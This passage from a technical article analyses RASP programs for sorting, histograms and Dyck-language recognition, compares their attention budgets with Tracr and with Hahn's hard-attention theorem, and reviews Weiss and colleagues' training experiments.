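Both b's, for example, select the first "b" and the first "c", so their count is 2. Without the condition on `has_prev`, they would select all four b's and c's. (At §, Weiss and colleagues print § instead of 0.)

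`hist` and `has_prev` use only tokens and indices, so their heads go in the first layer. They can't share a head because their selectors differ. `hist2` depends on both, so its head goes in the second layer. The program therefore needs three heads over two layers, for a budget of (2, 2).

The final head has to test the frequency, test for first copies and attend to §, but this doesn't need more depth. The first feed-forward layer can compute a single key that holds the frequency at first copies, "none" at later copies and a special value at §. The head then only has to check whether the key equals the query's frequency or the special value.

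A cheaper program exists. If k distinct tokens each occur f times, together they fill k × f positions. A program can therefore count all the positions with the same frequency, repeats included, and divide by that frequency:

```
hist2 = selector_width(select(hist, hist, ==)) / hist
```

On the same input, this gives 3/3 = 1 for an "a", 4/2 = 2 for a "b" and 3/1 = 3 for a "d". (Position 0 needs a separate rule, because `hist` is 0 there.) The elementwise division happens in the second feed-forward layer. The program doesn't use `has_prev`, so it needs one head per layer and has a budget of (2, 1). The published budget is a valid upper bound, but not the smallest one RASP can give.

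### Sorting

To sort a list, each token counts the tokens smaller than itself. That count is the token's place in the sorted list, since a token with three smaller ones goes after those three. With § at the front, the program is:

```
smaller     = select(tokens, tokens, <) or
              (select(tokens, tokens, ==) and select(indices, indices, <))
num_smaller = selector_width(smaller)
target_pos  = 0 if indices == 0 else num_smaller + 1
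sort        = aggregate(select(target_pos, indices, ==), tokens)
```

On "§cbad":

| | § | c | b | a | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `indices` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| `num_smaller` | not used | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| `target_pos` | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| `sort` | § | a | b | c | d |

In the last line of the program, the target positions are the keys and the indices are the queries. So position 1 attends to the token whose target position is 1, the "a" at position 3, and copies it.

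The program adds 1 to each count because § occupies position 0. Without the offset, the targets would be [0, 2, 1, 0, 3], so position 0 would select both § and "a", and no token would have target 4. The offset is 1 whether § comes before or after the letters in the alphabet, because a count made with a BOS token excludes position 0 even if the selector selects it.

The second half of `smaller` breaks ties. In "§bab", both b's have one smaller letter, so without a tie-break both would have a target of 2 and position 3 would get nothing. With the tie-break, the second "b" also counts the first, and the targets are [0, 2, 1, 3]. Equal tokens therefore keep their original order. That order doesn't matter for identical letters, but the full version of `sort` can arrange one sequence by the values of another, so items with equal keys may differ.

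The count takes one head in the first layer and the copying takes one in the second, which gives the published budget of (2, 1). It assumes that a single head can produce `smaller`, and no first-layer head can do so exactly, for the same reason that `or` fails in general. Consider a "b" at position 2:

- On "§aba", it should select positions 1 and 3. Both hold an "a", so the head must give the two positions equal scores.
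- On "§bbb", it should select position 1 but not position 3. Both hold a "b" and their position scores are equal, so the head can't separate them.

(As before, this assumes that no layer normalisation comes between the embeddings and the head.)

Using two heads solves the problem without adding a layer. No key can be both smaller than the query and equal to it, so the size of `smaller` is the sum of the sizes of its two halves. One head can count the smaller tokens, another can count the earlier equal tokens, and the feed-forward layer can add the results. On "§bab", the two counts for the letters are [1, 0, 1] and [0, 0, 1], which sum to [1, 0, 2]. Each half needs only one head because the first compares only tokens and the second combines its comparisons using only `and`. This version has a budget of (2, 2). The budget of (2, 1) holds without qualification when the input has no repeated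 tokens, since the tie-break is then unnecessary.

### Ordering tokens by frequency

The last of the four programs lists each distinct token once, from most to least frequent. A RASP program must return as many tokens as it receives, so it fills the remaining places with §. Given "§abbcc", it returns "§bca§§". The tokens "b" and "c" are equally frequent, so "b" comes first because it appears earlier in the input.

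The program sorts the first copies by frequency and pushes all later copies to the end, replacing them with §. A slightly simplified version is:

```
keys      = 1 if has_prev else -hist
values    = "§" if has_prev else tokens
most_freq = sort(values, keys)
```

Here `sort(values, keys)` arranges the values in increasing order of their keys:

| | § | a | b | b | c | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
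| `hist` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `has_prev` | F | F | F | T | F | T |
| `keys` | 0 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| `values` | § | a | b | § | c | § |
| `target_pos` | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| `most_freq` | § | b | c | a | § | § |

The first "b" and the first "c" both have a key of −2, so the tie-break gives "b" the earlier target. Negative frequencies put the most frequent tokens first. Every later copy of a token has a key of 1, so it sorts after all the first copies.

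The 2021 listing uses the frequency as the key and subtracts 20,000 from it for later copies. Sorting those keys in increasing order would put the padding first and the most frequent token last, so the sign of the keys has to change. Giving all later copies the same key also removes the need for a constant larger than any possible count.

The work falls into three layers:

| Layer | Attention | Feed-forward |
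|---|---|---|
| 1 | two heads, for `hist` and `has_prev` | `keys` and `values` |
| 2 | one head, which counts smaller keys | `target_pos` |
| 3 | one head, which copies `values` | nothing |

The tie-break requires nothing beyond the published budget of (3, 2). The head that compares the keys is already in the second layer, so the first feed-forward layer can combine each key with its position into a single value, and the head can compare those values in one test.

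### Sorting in Tracr

Tracr doesn't compile the tie-breaking selector, because its halves have different inputs. Lindner and colleagues' simplest sorting program, `sort_unique`, avoids the problem by requiring keys that are all different:

```
smaller    = select(keys, keys, <)
target_pos = selector_width(smaller)
sort       = aggregate(select(target_pos, indices, ==), vals)
```

The sorting program needs no offset, because Tracr numbers positions from the token after BOS. The listing in the Tracr paper uses `<=` instead of `<`, which includes each key in its own count and raises every target position by one. For [2, 4, 3, 1], the targets would be [2, 4, 3, 1] instead of [1, 3, 2, 0], and the 4 would disappear from the output because the last position is 3. DeepMind, the AI company behind Tracr, uses `<` in the library of example programs it published with the compiler.

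The target position is also the variable whose encoding changed when Lindner and colleagues compressed this model. The compressed model seemed to store it as a single number. A head can't match positions using that number alone, so the model must also have used other information about the key.

For repeated keys, DeepMind's library makes the keys different before sorting them. It adds a small amount that grows with the position:

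```
new_key = key + min_key · index / max_seq_len
```

With `min_key` set to 1 and a maximum length of 5, the list [2, 4, 1, 2] gives:

| | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `indices` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| new key | 2.0 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| `target_pos` | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| `sort` | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The two 2s become 2.0 and 2.6, so the earlier one comes first, and both stay between the 1 and the 4. The largest possible addition is slightly less than `min_key`, so the method is safe if `min_key` is no larger than the smallest gap between different keys. The library's documentation describes `min_key` as the minimum key value, which equals the smallest gap for keys 1, 2, 3 and so on but can exceed it for others. For the list [11, 10], setting `min_key` to 10 with a maximum length of 5 gives new keys of 11 and 12, and the program leaves the list unsorted.

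The Tracr paper describes the same idea, but its printed formula is (key + index + `min_key`) / `context_length`. This adds the full index to the key before dividing, so a 1 at position 3 would sort after a 2 at position 0.

Computing the new keys in a feed-forward layer is what gives the compiled model its extra layer:

| Layer | Attention | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no-op | new keys |
| 2 | counts smaller keys | `target_pos` |
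| 3 | copies the values | no-op |

The new keys also need many more dimensions. With 100 different keys and 100 positions, there are 10,000 possible sums, and Tracr's one-hot encoding needs a dimension for each. `sort_unique` needs only 100 dimensions for its keys. The two-head version of the tie-break would avoid both problems, since it compares tokens with tokens and positions with positions, but Tracr's published code doesn't support the `and` it needs.

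DeepMind's library also has a program that sorts by frequency without removing repeats, so [2, 4, 2, 1] becomes [2, 2, 4, 1]. It sorts on −`hist` and doesn't need `has_prev`, which reduces the RASP count to one head in each of three layers. Equally frequent tokens keep their input order, so the program leaves "baba" unchanged rather than grouping the a's and b's.

### Does sorting need full attention?

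A standard attention head scores every position against every other, so its computation grows with the square of the input length n. Some transformer variants reduce this computation by masking most pairs in a fixed pattern, which leaves on the order of n log n pairs or fewer.

In 2021, Weiss and colleagues used their sorting program to argue that every transformer variant restricted to O(n log n) operations loses expressive power. The program works for any length and any alphabet, and sorting requires at least on the order of n log n operations. They inferred that a standard transformer can make full use of at least that many of the n² operations in each head. In their 2025 slides, they only ask what sorting means for linear transformers, whose computation grows in proportion to n.

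The conclusion doesn't follow even if the bound applies. A model that performs far fewer than n log n operations can't do a task that needs at least that many. But a model that performs ten times n log n operations is also restricted to O(n log n), and the bound doesn't rule it out.

A more basic problem is that the bound applies only to algorithms that learn the order entirely by comparing pairs of tokens. A list of n different tokens can be in any of n! orders, and a yes/no comparison of two tokens can't be guaranteed to eliminate more than half of the orders still possible. Such algorithms therefore need at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is 525 for 100 tokens.

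If transformers could sort only by comparing pairs of tokens, a single attention layer would need far more than n log n pairs. Algorithms such as merge sort use the results of earlier comparisons to choose later ones, but an attention layer makes all its comparisons at once. If the layer never compares two tokens that are neighbours in the sorted order, swapping them changes none of the other comparisons, so the results don't determine which comes first. The layer would have to compare every pair, which means 4,950 comparisons for 100 tokens. Weiss and colleagues' program does all its comparing in one layer, so a mask that hides even one pair makes it fail on some inputs.

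But a head can also pass on the tokens themselves, and RASP lets a feed-forward layer apply any function to what arrives. With the trick of packing a whole input into one number, a program can sort using very few pairs:

1. In the first layer, position 0 attends to every position and collects the input as a single number, along with its length.
2. The first feed-forward layer unpacks the number, sorts the tokens and packs them again.
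3. In the second layer, every position attends to position 0 and copies the result.
4. The second feed-forward layer at position i unpacks the token that belongs there.

For 100 tokens, this program uses 100 pairs in each layer, or 200 in total, fewer than the 525 comparisons in the lower bound. The mask only has to allow 2n − 1 pairs. The program doesn't depend on a limited alphabet either. If the tokens are whole numbers, it can multiply each one by the logarithm of a different prime before adding them up, and the total determines every token because factorisation into primes is unique. The lower bound on comparisons therefore doesn't apply to a model with unrestricted feed-forward layers, which is the kind of model RASP describes.

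A real transformer couldn't run this program on long inputs, because the vector at position 0 would have to hold all the tokens, and it has a fixed width and limited precision. With a small alphabet, it would need to hold only the count of each token, which takes much less room. Sparse attention may well make sorting harder for real networks, but a proof would have to consider how much information can pass through the remaining pairs.

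Whether a model with masked attention can sort also depends on which pairs the mask allows. Suppose each position can attend only to the nearest log n positions on either side. This mask allows about 2n log n pairs, many more than the packing program needs. But information can move at most L log n positions in L layers, so on a long enough input, the model can't bring the smallest token from the end of the list to the front, whatever its feed-forward layers compute.

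## Programs for Dyck languages

Dyck-k is the language of correctly nested brackets of k types. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. For example, "([])" is in Dyck-2, but "([)]" isn't, because the ")" comes while "[" is still open. Theorists use these languages to test whether a model can handle nested structure, since every context-free language (one that a grammar of nested phrases can generate) can be built from a Dyck language with a few simple operations.

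A bracket checker usually reads from left to right, puts each opener on top of a stack, and removes the top opener when a closer arrives. A transformer has no stack and processes all positions in parallel, so a RASP program has to find the opener for every closer at once, in a fixed number of steps.

Dyck-k-PTF asks for a label at every position. The label is T if the input so far is balanced, P if more brackets could still balance it, and F if nothing could. Shuffle-Dyck is an easier language in which each bracket type only has to balance on its own. Some examples with two types:

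| Input | Dyck-2-PTF labels | In Dyck-2? | In shuffle-Dyck-2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "([])" | P P P T | yes | yes |
| "([)]" | P P F F | no | yes |
| "([" | P P | no | no |
| "())(" | P T F F | no | no |

### One type of bracket

With a single type, a program only has to count. Weiss and colleagues' program for Dyck-1-PTF, slightly condensed, is:

```
num_prevs(x) = (indices + 1) * aggregate(select(indices, indices, <=), x)

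balance = num_prevs(tokens == "(") - num_prevs(tokens == ")")
n_neg   = num_prevs(balance < 0)
label   = "F" if n_neg > 0 else ("T" if balance == 0 else "P")
```

The function `num_prevs` counts how many positions so far satisfy a condition. It doesn't need `selector_width`, because row i of the selector always contains exactly i + 1 positions. Multiplying the average by i + 1 therefore gives the count. On "())(":

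| | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openers so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| closers so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| `balance` | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| `n_neg` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `label` | P | T | F | F |

Layer 1 computes `balance`, and layer 2 computes `n_neg`. The program needs the second layer because a string can end with a balance of 0 without being balanced. In the last column, the balance is 0, but the ")" at position 2 has no matching "(".

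Every selector in this program looks only at the current position and earlier ones, so the program also works unchanged under a causal mask.

### Shuffle-Dyck

Shuffle-Dyck-2 is the task for which Weiss and colleagues rewrote Bhattamishra and colleagues' hand-built transformer in RASP. With square brackets in place of their curly ones, the program is roughly:

```
bal1    = frac_prevs("(") - frac_prevs(")")
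bal2    = frac_prevs("[") - frac_prevs("]")
had_neg = aggregate(select_all, bal1 < 0 or bal2 < 0) > 0
last    = select(indices, length - 1, ==)
end_0   = aggregate(last, bal1 == 0 and bal2 == 0)
result  = end_0 and not had_neg
```

Here `frac_prevs` gives the fraction of tokens so far that equal a given token, and `select_all` selects every position. The program needs only the sign of each balance, so it leaves the balances as fractions. On "([)]":

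| | ( | [ | ) | ] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `bal1` | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| `bal2` | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| `had_neg` | F | F | F | F |
| `end_0` | T | T | T | T |
| `result` | T | T | T | T |

Neither balance is ever negative, and both are 0 at the last position, so the program accepts the string.

Weiss and colleagues report that this program compiles to two layers with three heads in total. Counting by the same rules as for reversal gives four heads:

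| Layer | Selector | What the head computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | current and earlier positions | the four fractions |
| 1 | all positions | `length` |
| 2 | all positions | `had_neg` |
| 2 | last position | `end_0` |

The most likely explanation is that the published total leaves out `length`, although the count for reversal includes it. Three heads would be correct if every input ended with a special end marker, because a head could then find the last position by looking for that marker.

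The program can also work with two heads. If each opener of a bracket type counts as 1, each closer as −1 and everything else as 0, the type's final balance is zero exactly when the average over the whole input is zero. The head that computes `had_neg` already attends to the whole input, so it can also compute these averages. The program then needs neither `length` nor `end_0`, and its budget falls from (2, 2) to (2, 1).

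Lindner and colleagues include a program called `dyck-n` among their Tracr examples and describe it as checking whether n types of parentheses are balanced. It computes a separate balance for each type and checks that none is ever negative and that all are zero at the end. These are the conditions for shuffle-Dyck, so for two or more types the program accepts "([)]". Researchers who test interpretability tools on the compiled model therefore have no reason to expect a stack in it, or any step that pairs closers with openers.

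### Finding each closer's opener

For true Dyck-k, a program has to know which opener each closer belongs to. Weiss and colleagues' program finds it by depth, the number of brackets still open. The main steps are:

```
depth          = num_prevs(opens) - num_prevs(closes)
adjusted_depth = depth + 1 if closes else depth
same_depth     = select(adjusted_depth, adjusted_depth, ==) and
                 select(indices, indices, <=)
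depth_index    = selector_width(same_depth)
open_for_close = select(opens, True, ==) and same_depth and
                 select(depth_index, depth_index - 1, ==)
matched_opener = aggregate(open_for_close, tokens, "-")
mismatch       = closes and (matched_opener + tokens) not in pairs
had_problem    = num_prevs(mismatch or depth < 0) > 0
label          = "F" if had_problem else ("T" if depth == 0 else "P")
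```

The s-ops `opens` and `closes` mark the opening and closing brackets of every type, and `pairs` is a fixed list such as "()" and "[]". On "(())()":

| | ( | ( | ) | ) | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `indices` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| `depth` | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `adjusted_depth` | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `depth_index` | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| position of the opener | | | 1 | 0 | | 4 |
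| `label` | P | P | P | T | P | T |

An opener raises the depth and its closer lowers it, so the depth after the opener equals the depth before the closer. The adjusted depth uses the depth before each closer, which gives both brackets of a pair the same value.

Several pairs can share a depth, as the pairs at positions (0, 3) and (4, 5) do here, so the program numbers the brackets at each depth from left to right. Openers and closers at a given depth alternate, because one pair must close before another can open at the same depth. The opener for a closer is therefore the bracket at the same depth whose number is one lower. For example, the last closer is number 4 at depth 1, and its opener is number 3.

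The paper's example gives the numbering as [1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3], but the last number should be 4 because four brackets in this string have an adjusted depth of 1. The code counts this correctly. If the last number were 3, the program would look for an opener numbered 2, find only a closer, and label a balanced string F.

The rest of the program copies each opener to its closer and checks the pair. On "([)]", the adjusted depths are [1, 2, 2, 1], so the ")" retrieves the "[" before it. Since "[)" isn't in the list of pairs, `had_problem` marks that position and every later one as F. A closer with no opener may retrieve any token, because the depth is already negative and the label is F regardless.

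### Counting layers, and a neutral token

The program chains four aggregates. Layer 1 computes the depth with one head. Layer 2 numbers the brackets with two heads, because `selector_width` needs a second head when the input has no BOS token. Layers 3 and 4 use one head each, to retrieve the openers and then to look for earlier problems. The program therefore needs four layers with at most two heads per layer, a budget of (4, 2).

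The budget is the same for every k because no selector distinguishes a round bracket from a square one.

In standard RASP, a small change removes the extra head in layer 2. If each closer leaves itself out when it selects the earlier brackets at its depth, it selects exactly the brackets that its opener selected, so any average over them is the same for both. One such average is the fraction of openers, which is 1 for the first pair at a given depth, 2/3 for the second and 3/5 for the third. One head can compute these fractions, and a program can use them in place of the numbers to match each closer with an opener. This gives a budget of (4, 1) without a BOS token.

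The published program also mishandles neutral (non-bracket) tokens, which affects the experiments because Weiss and colleagues trained their Dyck models on inputs that could contain them. The program numbers every position at a given depth, including neutral ones. On "(a)", the "a" is number 2 and the ")" is number 3, so the program searches for an opening bracket numbered 2, finds none and returns F. Giving neutral tokens their own depth value fixes this without adding an attention head.

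### The `select_best` operator

A RASP selector evaluates each pair of positions separately, so it can't select only the last opener at the right depth, although a softmax head can. Most of the work in layer 2 would be unnecessary if the selector could do this.

Weiss and colleagues therefore imagine two additions to the language. The operation `score` works like `select`, but it multiplies the key by the query to give a number instead of testing them for true or false. The operation `select_best` takes a selector and these scores and keeps only the highest-scoring selected position in each row. For example, with scores of 0, 1 and 2 in every row:

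```
selected before      selected after
T   T   T            F   F   T
T   T   F            F   T   F
F   F   F            F   F   F
```

With the position as the score, the opener for each closer is:

```
candidates     = same_depth and select(opens, True, ==)
open_for_close = select_best(candidates, score(indices, 1))
```

In "(())()", the last closer has two candidates, the openers at positions 0 and 4, and `select_best` keeps the one at 4. The closer at position 3 has only the opener at 0, because the one at position 1 has a different depth. The program no longer needs the numbering, so retrieving the openers moves up to layer 2:

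| Layer | Standard program | With `select_best` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | depth (one head) | depth (one head) |
| 2 | numbering (two heads) | retrieving openers (one head) |
| 3 | retrieving openers (one head) | earlier problems (one head) |
| 4 | earlier problems (one head) | |

The budget falls to (3, 1). Neutral tokens cause no trouble in this version because they are never candidates.

A real head can imitate `select_best` by adding a small bonus to the attention logit for each step to the right. Suppose the bonus is 10 per position and inputs have up to 100 tokens. Of two adjacent candidates, the later one then gets e^10, or about 22,000, times as much attention. The bonus can differ by up to 990 between positions, so passing each of the other tests has to add at least 1,000 to the logit, or a later position that fails a test could outweigh the correct opener. The head's weights therefore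 have to grow with the maximum input length.

### Hahn's theorem on hard attention

These programs seem to conflict with a well-known impossibility result. Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that hard-attention transformers with any fixed number of layers and heads can't recognise Dyck-2. A hard-attention head attends only to the position with the highest score, or to the first such position if several tie.

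Hahn proves this for Dyck-1, which is enough because a network that could recognise Dyck-2 could also recognise strings with only one type of bracket. In the proof, Hahn fixes some of the input in advance. For an input of 1,000 brackets, he makes the first 200 openers and the last 200 closers, then fixes up to 100 more, choosing ones that attract the heads' attention. On long enough inputs, these can always be chosen so that the network's answer depends on only a limited number of the remaining brackets, and that limit is the same however long the input is. At least 500 brackets are still free. The 200 openers at the front ensure that the fixed brackets can't make the balance negative by themselves, so some ways of filling in the free brackets balance the string and others don't, and the network can't tell them all apart.

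The theorem doesn't apply to RASP because `aggregate` can average over many positions. *Transformers as Transducers* (Strobl, Angluin and colleagues, 2024) calls Hahn's version of attention unique-hard attention and contrasts it with average-hard attention, in which a head divides its weight equally among all the positions that tie for the highest score. RASP's selectors behave like average-hard attention. When a row selects 1,000 positions, changing the value at any one of them changes the average.

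Computing the depth is the only step of the `select_best` program that depends on averaging. Retrieving an opener means copying from a single position, which unique-hard attention does well. The search for earlier problems doesn't need an average either, since a head can attend to a problem if there is one and output the value at the position it attends to. Hahn uses the same method to show that hard attention can check whether a string of 0s and 1s contains a 0.

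Strobl and colleagues define S-RASP, a dialect with running totals and an operation that picks the rightmost position passing a test. They prove that average-hard attention transformers with a mask and suitable position encodings can run any S-RASP program. The `select_best` program translates into S-RASP almost line by line. Running totals give the depth, and the rightmost operation finds the opener. S-RASP can't combine the depth test with a test for openers, but giving every closer a key of 0 has the same effect. So these transformers can solve Dyck-k-PTF at any depth.

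The Dyck programs may need more than three layers. In Strobl and colleagues' construction, a running total takes two attention layers, the first to compute an average and the second to undo the division by the number of positions. RASP does the second step with the multiplication in `num_prevs`, which adds nothing to its layer count, but no single feed-forward layer of fixed size can do that multiplication exactly for inputs of every length.

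### Softmax attention

Hahn separately shows that, for ordinary softmax attention, changing one input symbol changes the vector at the last position by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the input length. This holds if the weights stay the same for every input length and the network's operations are smooth. For example, if the input is "[" followed by 500 copies of "()", the next closer has to be "]". Changing the first bracket to "(" changes the required closer to ")". Because the two inputs differ in only one of 1,001 symbols, their final vectors are almost the same, and the network can't confidently predict the right closer for both.

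Hahn concludes that the network's average prediction loss on Dyck-2 stays at least a fixed amount above the best possible value, however long the inputs get. This is weaker than the result for hard attention, because the network could still give the right bracket a slightly higher probability than the wrong one every time. Hahn explains that proving equally strong limits for softmax attention would settle a major open problem in computational complexity.

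RASP avoids this result too, because it doesn't hold the weights fixed. A row that selects one position passes on that position's value in full, however long the input is. A softmax head can do this only if the gap between its logits grows with the input length.

### Bounded depth

Human sentences rarely nest clauses more than three deep, so a limit on depth is reasonable for modelling language. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) studies the strings of Dyck-k whose depth never exceeds a fixed D and gives two constructions.

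One construction uses unique-hard attention and D + 1 layers. In each layer, every bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on either side. If an opener and a closer to its right attend to each other, they either match or reveal an error. On "(())()", the brackets at positions 1 and 2 match in layer 1, as do those at 4 and 5. This leaves no unmatched brackets between positions 0 and 3, so those two match in layer 2. The final layer checks that every bracket has matched without an error.

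This doesn't contradict Hahn's theorem. His proof starts the string with n/5 openers in a row, which exceeds the bounded language's depth limit D once n is more than 5D. The proof also requires a language in which no small part of the input can settle the answer, but here a run of D + 1 openers is enough to rule a string out. If the nesting depth were unlimited, this construction would need an unlimited number of layers.

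The other construction has two layers for any D and closely resembles the `select_best` program. The first layer averages over the input so far, counting openers as 1 and closers as −1, which gives the depth divided by the position. The feed-forward part and layer normalisation turn this into a point on a circle, with a different angle for each depth. In the second layer, the attention score for key j is:

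```
score(i, j) = 20·D²·(point_i · point_j) + 2·(1 if j is an opener else 0) + j/n
```

The first term is largest when the two depths are equal. The second favours openers, and the third breaks ties in favour of the most recent one. The head therefore attends to the innermost bracket that is still open, which determines the closer that may come next.

Yao and colleagues' network needs one layer fewer than the `select_best` program because it has a different task, which is to predict which brackets may come next. A string counts as part of the language only if the network gives every bracket a high enough probability. A bad bracket gets a low probability where it occurs, so later positions don't need to check for it. In Dyck-k-PTF, every label after a bad bracket has to be F, and detecting that earlier bracket takes another layer.

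Bounding the depth alone wouldn't avoid Hahn's result on softmax attention, because a shallow string can still be long. A string with one "[" and 500 copies of "()" is only two brackets deep. Yao and colleagues avoid the result with layer normalisation, which can magnify a difference of size 1/n by a factor of about n. Their second layer also has a head that attends to exactly one position.

The assumptions compare as follows:

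| Result | How a head attends | Depth | Precision | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hahn: can't recognise Dyck-2 | one position | unlimited | unlimited | any fixed number |
| Yao and colleagues: recognises bounded Dyck-k | one position | at most D | grows with log n | D + 1 |
| Yao and colleagues: generates bounded Dyck-k | averages in layer 1, one position in layer 2 | at most D | grows with log n | 2 |
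| Weiss and colleagues: solves Dyck-k-PTF | averages | unlimited | exact numbers | 4, or 3 with `select_best` |

Precision is the number of bits used for each number in the network. Yao and colleagues prove that hard-attention networks need precision that grows at least as fast as log n for inputs of length n, even when the nesting depth is at most 2, because with fewer bits a vector of fixed size can't give every position a different code. For 1,000 positions, log n is about 10 bits. RASP meets the requirement because its numbers are exact. Hahn's theorem already allows unlimited precision, so more precision wouldn't help the networks it covers.

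Weiss and colleagues presented their program as the first demonstration that transformers can fully recognise Dyck-k for every k. They argued that earlier constructions, including that of Yao and colleagues, left open whether transformers can handle unlimited depth with more than one type of bracket. That claim is too strong, because Yao and colleagues note that their two-layer construction works without a depth limit under extra conditions, such as giving the network the input length. They add that training may not find that solution in practice.

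The distinction between bounded and unlimited depth matters less for a model with a maximum input length. A balanced string of 100 brackets is at most 50 deep, so a construction with D = 50 covers every balanced string that a model limited to 100 brackets could receive. The hard-attention version would need 51 layers, while the version that averages would still need only two.

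## Testing the budgets on trained transformers

Weiss and colleagues derived their budgets from programs alone, then tested the budgets by training transformers. They checked whether models of the predicted size learn the tasks, whether smaller models do worse, and whether a model can be trained to follow the RASP program.

Weiss and colleagues used models with 256-dimensional vectors and 512 hidden units in each feed-forward layer. They trained each model for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) on 50,000 sequences of up to 100 tokens, and kept 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The inputs were random, with 100 different symbols for reversing and sorting, 26 for the histogram and frequency tasks, and 3 or 5 for the Dyck tasks, counting one neutral token. Random bracket sequences usually become illegal early, so they favoured legal prefixes in the Dyck inputs to stop most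 labels from being F. For each task and size they trained four models, using two learning rates and two rates of decay.

### Models of the predicted size

The best of the four models for each task scored as follows on the test set:

| Task | Budget (L, H) | Best accuracy | Attention matches the program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | (2, 1) | 99.99% | partly |
| Histogram, with BOS | (1, 1) | 100% | yes |
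| Histogram, without BOS | (1, 2) | 99.97% | no |
| Double histogram | (2, 2) | 99.58% | no |
| Sort | (2, 1) | 99.96% | no |
| Most frequent | (3, 2) | 95.99% | no |
| Dyck-1-PTF | (2, 1) | 99.67% | no |
| Dyck-2-PTF | (3, 1) | 99.85% | no |

Seven of the eight scores are above 99.5%, so the budgets were large enough for those tasks, at least on inputs of up to 100 tokens. (The Dyck-2 budget belongs to the program that uses the imagined `select_best` operator.)

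The score for listing tokens by frequency is less impressive than it looks. The inputs use only 26 letters, so most of the output for a long input is padding. With lengths spread evenly up to 100, a model that always answered with the padding symbol § would score about 61%. If the best model got all the padding right, it was wrong on about one in ten of the other tokens.

Weiss and colleagues compared the models' attention patterns with those of the programs by eye. In the reversal model, the second layer's head attended to the opposite end of the input, as the program does. The first layer's head favoured the last position, whereas the program attends equally to every position to compute the length. Most of the other models gave correct answers with attention patterns unlike those of their programs, and later studies have looked at what such models compute instead.

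### Supervising the attention

Ordinary training scores a model only on its answers. To test whether a transformer can represent the program's own solution, Weiss and colleagues added a penalty for attending to the wrong places. For each training input, the RASP program gives the attention pattern that each head should have. If a row selects two positions, each should get a weight of 1/2. The penalty is the mean squared difference between these weights and the model's. Because this penalty is small compared with the ordinary loss, they multiplied it by 100.

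They did this for three of the harder tasks, with one model per task and 250 epochs:

| Task | Symbols | Accuracy with supervised attention |
|---|---|---|
| Double histogram | 26 | 99.9% |
| Sort | 52 | 99.0% |
| Most frequent | 26 | 99.9% |

The plotted attention patterns closely resembled the program's. So transformers of these sizes can come close to those patterns and still answer correctly, although without supervision they had learned different ones.

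The most useful result is the one for the frequency task. The model had the same three layers of two heads as the models that reached at most 95.99% without supervision. Their errors therefore came from training and not from a lack of capacity. (The longer training may also have helped, but Weiss and colleagues note that the supervised models reached high accuracy well before the end.)

Supervision doesn't fully determine what the model computes. The frequency program needs only one head in each of its last two layers, so the second head there had no target and could have contributed something that isn't in the program. The penalty also controls only where a head attends, not which values it carries or what the feed-forward layers do with them.

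### Smaller models

A budget could be sufficient and still be far too generous. Weiss and colleagues therefore trained models with one head fewer per layer, with one layer fewer, and with one layer fewer but twice as many heads. In the last case they also doubled the size of the vectors, so that each head kept the same share. The figures are averages over the runs, and a dash marks a size that they didn't train:

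| Task | Budget | At the budget | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads | One head fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | (2, 1) | 99.9 | 23.1 | 41.2 | – |
| Histogram, without BOS | (1, 2) | 99.9 | – | – | 91.9 |
| Double histogram | (2, 2) | 99.0 | 40.5 | 83.5 | 73.5 |
| Sort | (2, 1) | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.9 | – |
| Most frequent | (3, 2) | 93.9 | 84.0 | 90.2 | 92.1 |
| Dyck-1-PTF | (2, 1) | 99.3 | 96.9 | 96.4 | – |
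| Dyck-2-PTF | (3, 1) | 99.7 | 98.8 | 94.1 | – |

Accuracy drops most clearly on reversal. Guessing among 100 symbols would score about 1%, so the one-layer models learned something, but they got most tokens wrong. Removing a layer also greatly reduces accuracy on the double histogram.

Sorting is the clear exception. One layer was almost as good as two, and one layer with two heads did slightly better than a model of the predicted size. With a fixed alphabet, one head can measure how often each symbol occurs, and each position can then compute its own output.

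The Dyck results are harder to interpret. Removing a layer roughly quadrupled the share of wrong labels, from 0.7% to 3.1% for Dyck-1 and from 0.3% to 1.2% for Dyck-2. But accuracy fell by only 2.4 and 0.9 percentage points, which taken alone looks as if the prediction narrowly failed.

### Accuracy per token and per sequence

All these scores count individual tokens. A program that solves a task gets every token right, so the share of sequences with no errors would be a better test. Weiss and colleagues don't report it. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy per token would get a whole sequence of 50 tokens right with a probability of 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. For the Dyck tasks, the same calculation gives:

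| | Per token | Whole sequences of 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1, two layers | 99.3% | 70% |
| Dyck-1, one layer | 96.9% | 21% |
| Dyck-2, three layers | 99.7% | 86% |
| Dyck-2, two layers | 98.8% | 55% |

On this scale, the missing layer makes a large difference. But errors in these tasks are probably not independent. Once a prefix is illegal, every later label is F, so a model that misses one bad bracket may get a long run of labels wrong. When errors cluster in a few sequences, more of the others are perfect. A per-token accuracy of 97% could mean that 97% of sequences are perfect and the rest are wrong throughout, or that every 50-token sequence contains one or two errors.

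### Failed training and missing capacity

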